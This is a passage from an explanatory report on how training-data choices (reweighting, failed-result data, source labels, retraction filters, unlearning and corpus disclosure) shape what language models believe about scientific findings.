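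Repeating documents too many times can also hurt a model's performance. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method that set Olmo 3's data mix, cites evidence that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss in performance. A developer could stay within that limit by including each unsupportive document four times and dropping a third of the supporting ones, which leaves 80 on each side.

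The larger obstacle is that developers weight sources and topics, not conclusions. Someone would first have to sort documents by what they conclude about each claim. A language model could do this, but it might misclassify a null result that has a favourable abstract. The usual way of choosing weights would also require a great deal of computing. Chen and colleagues' method needs about three small trial models per group of documents, so 10,000 disputed claims with two sides each would require about 60,000 trial models.

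### Adding failed results

Failed experiments can supply evidence that reweighting can't. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, using a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients, written as text. The model had already been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, and the researchers trained it further on reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring-shaped molecule.

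The researchers had 220 successful reactions for this training, and made a smaller set of 22 to imitate a field where successes are rare. Both sets came with 748 failures, which the researchers generated by moving the halogen to the wrong place on the molecule rather than by running real experiments.

One version of the model trained only on the successes. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a separate program scores the model's predictions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. That program had learned from both successes and failures. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted successful reactions it had not trained on.

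| Successful reactions in training | Successes only | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Failures helped when successes were scarce, but the gain was only about six of the 164 test reactions. With ten times as many successes, ordinary training worked better. The two versions were also trained differently, so some of the gain could have come from reinforcement learning itself.

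A second experiment used real laboratory data and counted a reaction as failed if it yielded 1% or less of the product. The version that learned from failures did better both when successes were scarce (64.4% against 61.0%) and when they were plentiful (89.1% against 87.7%). On the final test reactions, the gain with scarce successes was only 1.4 percentage points.

The experiments show that a language model can learn something from failures if the training method marks which results are failures, but not that adding ordinary papers with null results to a corpus would correct a chatbot's beliefs about medicine. Those papers would help more directly by raising the proportion of null results in the corpus, but only if there were enough of them to offset the retellings of positive findings.

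### Null-result databases

Most failed experiments are still unavailable for training. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that electronic lab notebooks could make it easier for chemists to share failed reactions, but that the change in culture will probably take a long time. Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make economic sense, because finding a record of someone else's failure could cost more than repeating the experiment. Language models can search such records quickly, so publishing them is now more worthwhile.

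Chauhan proposes a database in which each entry gives the hypothesis, the method, the outcome, the effect size with a confidence interval, the source of the record, and a link to any plan the researchers registered in advance. Search tools could use it immediately, and developers could include it in their next training corpus.

One objection to reporting failures is that many of them teach nothing. A reaction may fail because the flask was dirty, or a computer simulation because of a bad setting. Lee accepts this and warns that many careless reports might be worse than the current lack of reports. Lee would sort failures into three types: studies with flawed methods, sound studies that found no effect, and studies where it is unclear whether the method was flawed or there was no effect to find. Sound null results are nearly always informative, but a flawed method is worth reporting only if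 others are likely to make the same mistake.

Even sound null results vary greatly in how much evidence they provide. In the earlier example of a treatment that raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 50 people per group misses the effect 83% of the time. If the treatment does nothing, the study finds no benefit 97.5% of the time. A null result is therefore only about 1.2 times (0.975 / 0.83) as likely when the treatment does nothing as when it works. With 400 people per group, the ratio is about 5. Roughly ten null results from the small studies provide as much evidence as one from the large study. A database that recorded only "no effect" would hide this difference, which is why Chauhan's confidence intervals are important.

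Lee also proposes an experiment to test whether the sorting matters. Models would predict the outcomes of clinical trials after reading about successful related trials, failed ones, or both, with or without an explanation of why they failed. Lee expects successes alone to make the predictions worse and explained failures to help the most, but has not reported results.

### Labelling sources

A developer can also keep every document and tell the model where each one came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model used the address to help predict the document but did not have to predict the address itself. The last 10% of training used text without addresses, because a model trained only on documents with addresses did much worse on questions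 that lacked one.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost.

The labels also gave users some control over the output. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% when they began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned to write differently for different sites. That could help with scientific questions, but it does not show that the model favored one site's claims over another's when they conflicted.

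Replacing each address with a random code worked just as well, so the model did not need to recognise a famous name such as Wikipedia. Knowing which documents belonged together was enough. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model might still have learned which codes marked useful sources, which would explain the gain. The other possible explanation is that grouping documents helps a model organise what it learns.

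Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a more limited benefit. Full web addresses let their model match ordinary training with 40% less data when each test question came with five worked examples, but there was almost no gain without the examples. When they tried Gao and colleagues' procedure, it did not beat ordinary training, possibly because they used different data and tests. Labelling each document with a score for educational quality did not help either, and adding these labels to the addresses cancelled out the addresses' benefit. Marking text as better may therefore not be enough to make a model learn more from it.

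Experiments with artificial facts provide stronger evidence that labels can make a model discount a source. For *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots. Some descriptions were attributed to two news sources that disagreed, while others named no source but each matched one of the two. The models learned to answer in line with the source that the unattributed descriptions matched more often.

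Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model learned more from definitions with a reliable tag, and that this effect grew as the tag became a better guide to accuracy. When the tags were highly accurate guides, the model learned more from false definitions with the reliable tag than from true ones with the unreliable tag. A label for prestigious journals could likewise make a model more confident in the mistakes those journals publish.

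Labels might also help a model report where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added a unique code to each of 100,000 documents about invented people. They then trained the model to answer questions and give the code of the document that contained the answer. The model could do this reasonably well even for documents not covered in this second phase of training, provided it had been trained on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders.

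With such codes, a user could check whether a recalled finding came from a retracted paper. But each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources or cite several at once. Real findings appear in many documents, and the model might cite a news story when the user wants the trial.

Dates are another possible label. Gao and colleagues cite Dhingra and colleagues (2022), who trained models on text marked with its date. Dates could help a model tell an old consensus from a new one, although they would not show which is right.

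### Filtering out retracted papers

Developers can check whether a journal has retracted a paper without judging the paper's quality themselves. Crossref, an organisation that registers permanent identifiers for papers, records many retraction notices. The Retraction Watch Database, started by journalists who report on retractions, has well over 50,000 entries. Before training, a program could look up each paper in these records by its identifier, or by its title and authors if the copy has no identifier. It could then delete the retracted papers or mark them as retracted.

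Deleting a retracted paper is probably better than adding a warning to it, since Slocum and colleagues found that warnings at the top of false documents did little to stop models from believing them. The developer could keep the retraction notice and add a document explaining what was wrong with the finding.

A filter like this misses most of the retellings. In the earlier example, ten papers support a claim and ten oppose it, and journals retract four of the supporting papers. If each paper also has five retellings, the corpus starts with 60 documents on each side. Removing the four retracted papers and their retellings would leave 36 supporting documents against 60 opposing ones. A filter that removes only the papers leaves 56 supporting documents, so it makes just one-sixth of the correction.

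Some retellings of retracted findings remain uncorrected for years. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors took a median of 228 days to correct citations to retracted papers in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences, and 2,720 days, or more than seven years, in the life sciences. Researchers also keep citing problematic papers. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 170 articles by one author, in which retractions and other warnings did not seem to reduce citations. That author's papers may be unusual. Still, a developer would have to look for retracted claims as well as the retracted papers themselves.

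The same records can help test search tools. Chauhan proposes a score of 1 minus the share of supporting citations that point to retracted papers without warning the reader. An answer that relies on 20 papers, including two unflagged retracted ones, would score 0.9. Because retractions are rare, a tool that ignores them could still average about 0.998 on ordinary questions, so the score is useful mainly for subjects with many retractions. Stem cell research is one such subject. Chauhan cites a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers.

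### Removing a claim after training

Journals retract some papers only after a model has learned from them. Training a new model without those papers is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust an existing model to remove what it learned from them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested several of these methods on claims from papers in the Dolma corpus, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted.

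The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims. They used the first set to make the model forget the claims and the second to check whether it had forgotten the claims themselves or only the answers to the first set. They also asked about claims from related papers, which the model was supposed to remember.

One method, gradient difference, reverses normal training on the questions to be forgotten, which makes the old answers less probable, and continues normal training on material to be kept. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the old answers as replies to avoid, and the researchers combined it with training on material to be kept. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers. The last column shows scores on MMLU, the broad exam-style test.

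| Model and method | Questions used for forgetting | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from related papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 88% | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 86% | 59% |
| NPO | 63% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85% | 76% | 84% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| NPO | 33% | 13% | 66% | 51% |

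Gradient difference did little damage, but most of the forgetting was limited to the questions it used. After it halved Olmo's score on one set of questions, Olmo still answered 78% of the other set correctly. NPO made Llama fail both sets, but also lowered its score by 18 percentage points on related papers and by 14 on MMLU.

Even that may not be true forgetting, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that had merely forgotten the claims should have got more than 13% right by guessing. In another run, the score fell below 2%. Llama may have learned to avoid the correct answers or to reply in the wrong format. The high scores before unlearning may also overstate what the model had learned from the paper, because a model can sometimes work out the answer without having read it. The researchers tested only fairly small models, so larger ones may respond differently.

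Teaching a model the correct answer may work better than making it forget the wrong one. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, directly editing the parameters associated with a fact often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others. Training on thousands of varied documents changed the belief more thoroughly. At 1 to 5 million tokens per claim, correcting one claim from each of 50,000 retracted papers would take 50 to 250 billion tokens, or about 1 to 4% of the text in Olmo 3's first training phase. A large developer could afford this, but nobody has tried so many corrections at once, and they might interfere with each other. Many retracted papers also provide no correct answer to teach, because a retraction often means only that the evidence is unreliable.

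### Disclosing what a corpus contains

Outsiders cannot check for any of these biases without knowing what a developer trained on. Chauhan suggests that journals and conferences require a "corpus card" from anyone who submits work done by an AI research system. The card would state the system's sources, the date of its latest literature, how it handles retractions, and whether its own reports can re-enter the collection. It would also give the share of recorded claims with a null or failed result, which is 8% in Chauhan's invented example.

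That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often experiments in the field fail. If 10% fail, a share of 8% would mean that the corpus includes nearly all the failures, but if half fail, it would mean that most are missing. A more useful card would compare the corpus with an outside list, for example by reporting how many trials in a public registry have positive results in the corpus and how many have null results. It would also give the weight of each source, since null results have little influence if the developer rarely samples them.

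A developer that licenses papers usually can't publish them, but it could publish their identifiers. Researchers could then look up the papers' conclusions and calculate the selection ratios for access and collection themselves.

The European Union requires much less. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must give the types of data and their size in broad ranges, name large public datasets, and state whether they used licensed, user-provided or AI-generated data. For text from the web, they must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of websites by amount of content. This list may show that a developer crawled a journal's website, but not which papers the developer kept, how often it repeated them, or whether it removed retracted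 ones.

### Who decides what good science is?

These methods all give curators some power over what models believe. Someone who reweights the literature on a drug must decide which papers count against it and how many studies are missing. A curator who wrongly thinks a field is biased could suppress a true finding, and because developers share datasets, the mistake could spread to many models. Minority views would be especially vulnerable, since a filter for "good science" might remove a correct criticism on a blog and keep the flawed journal article it criticises.

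The usual reply to objections about curation is that developers already choose what models learn from. Olmo 3's filter favours pages that resemble Reddit answers, and its developers used test scores to choose the mix of sources. No corpus is neutral, since even an unfiltered crawl depends on what journals published and which sites blocked the crawler.

Curation is unavoidable, as this reply says, but that does not justify every kind. A filter for writing style can favour one side of a dispute by accident, but weighting papers by their conclusions favours one side by design, and whoever sets the weights can get the answer they want. Adding missing trials from a public registry requires much less trust in the developer, because the same rule can be applied to every drug without deciding in advance which ones work. Retraction filters also rely on an outside record, but journals can take many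 years to retract a paper.
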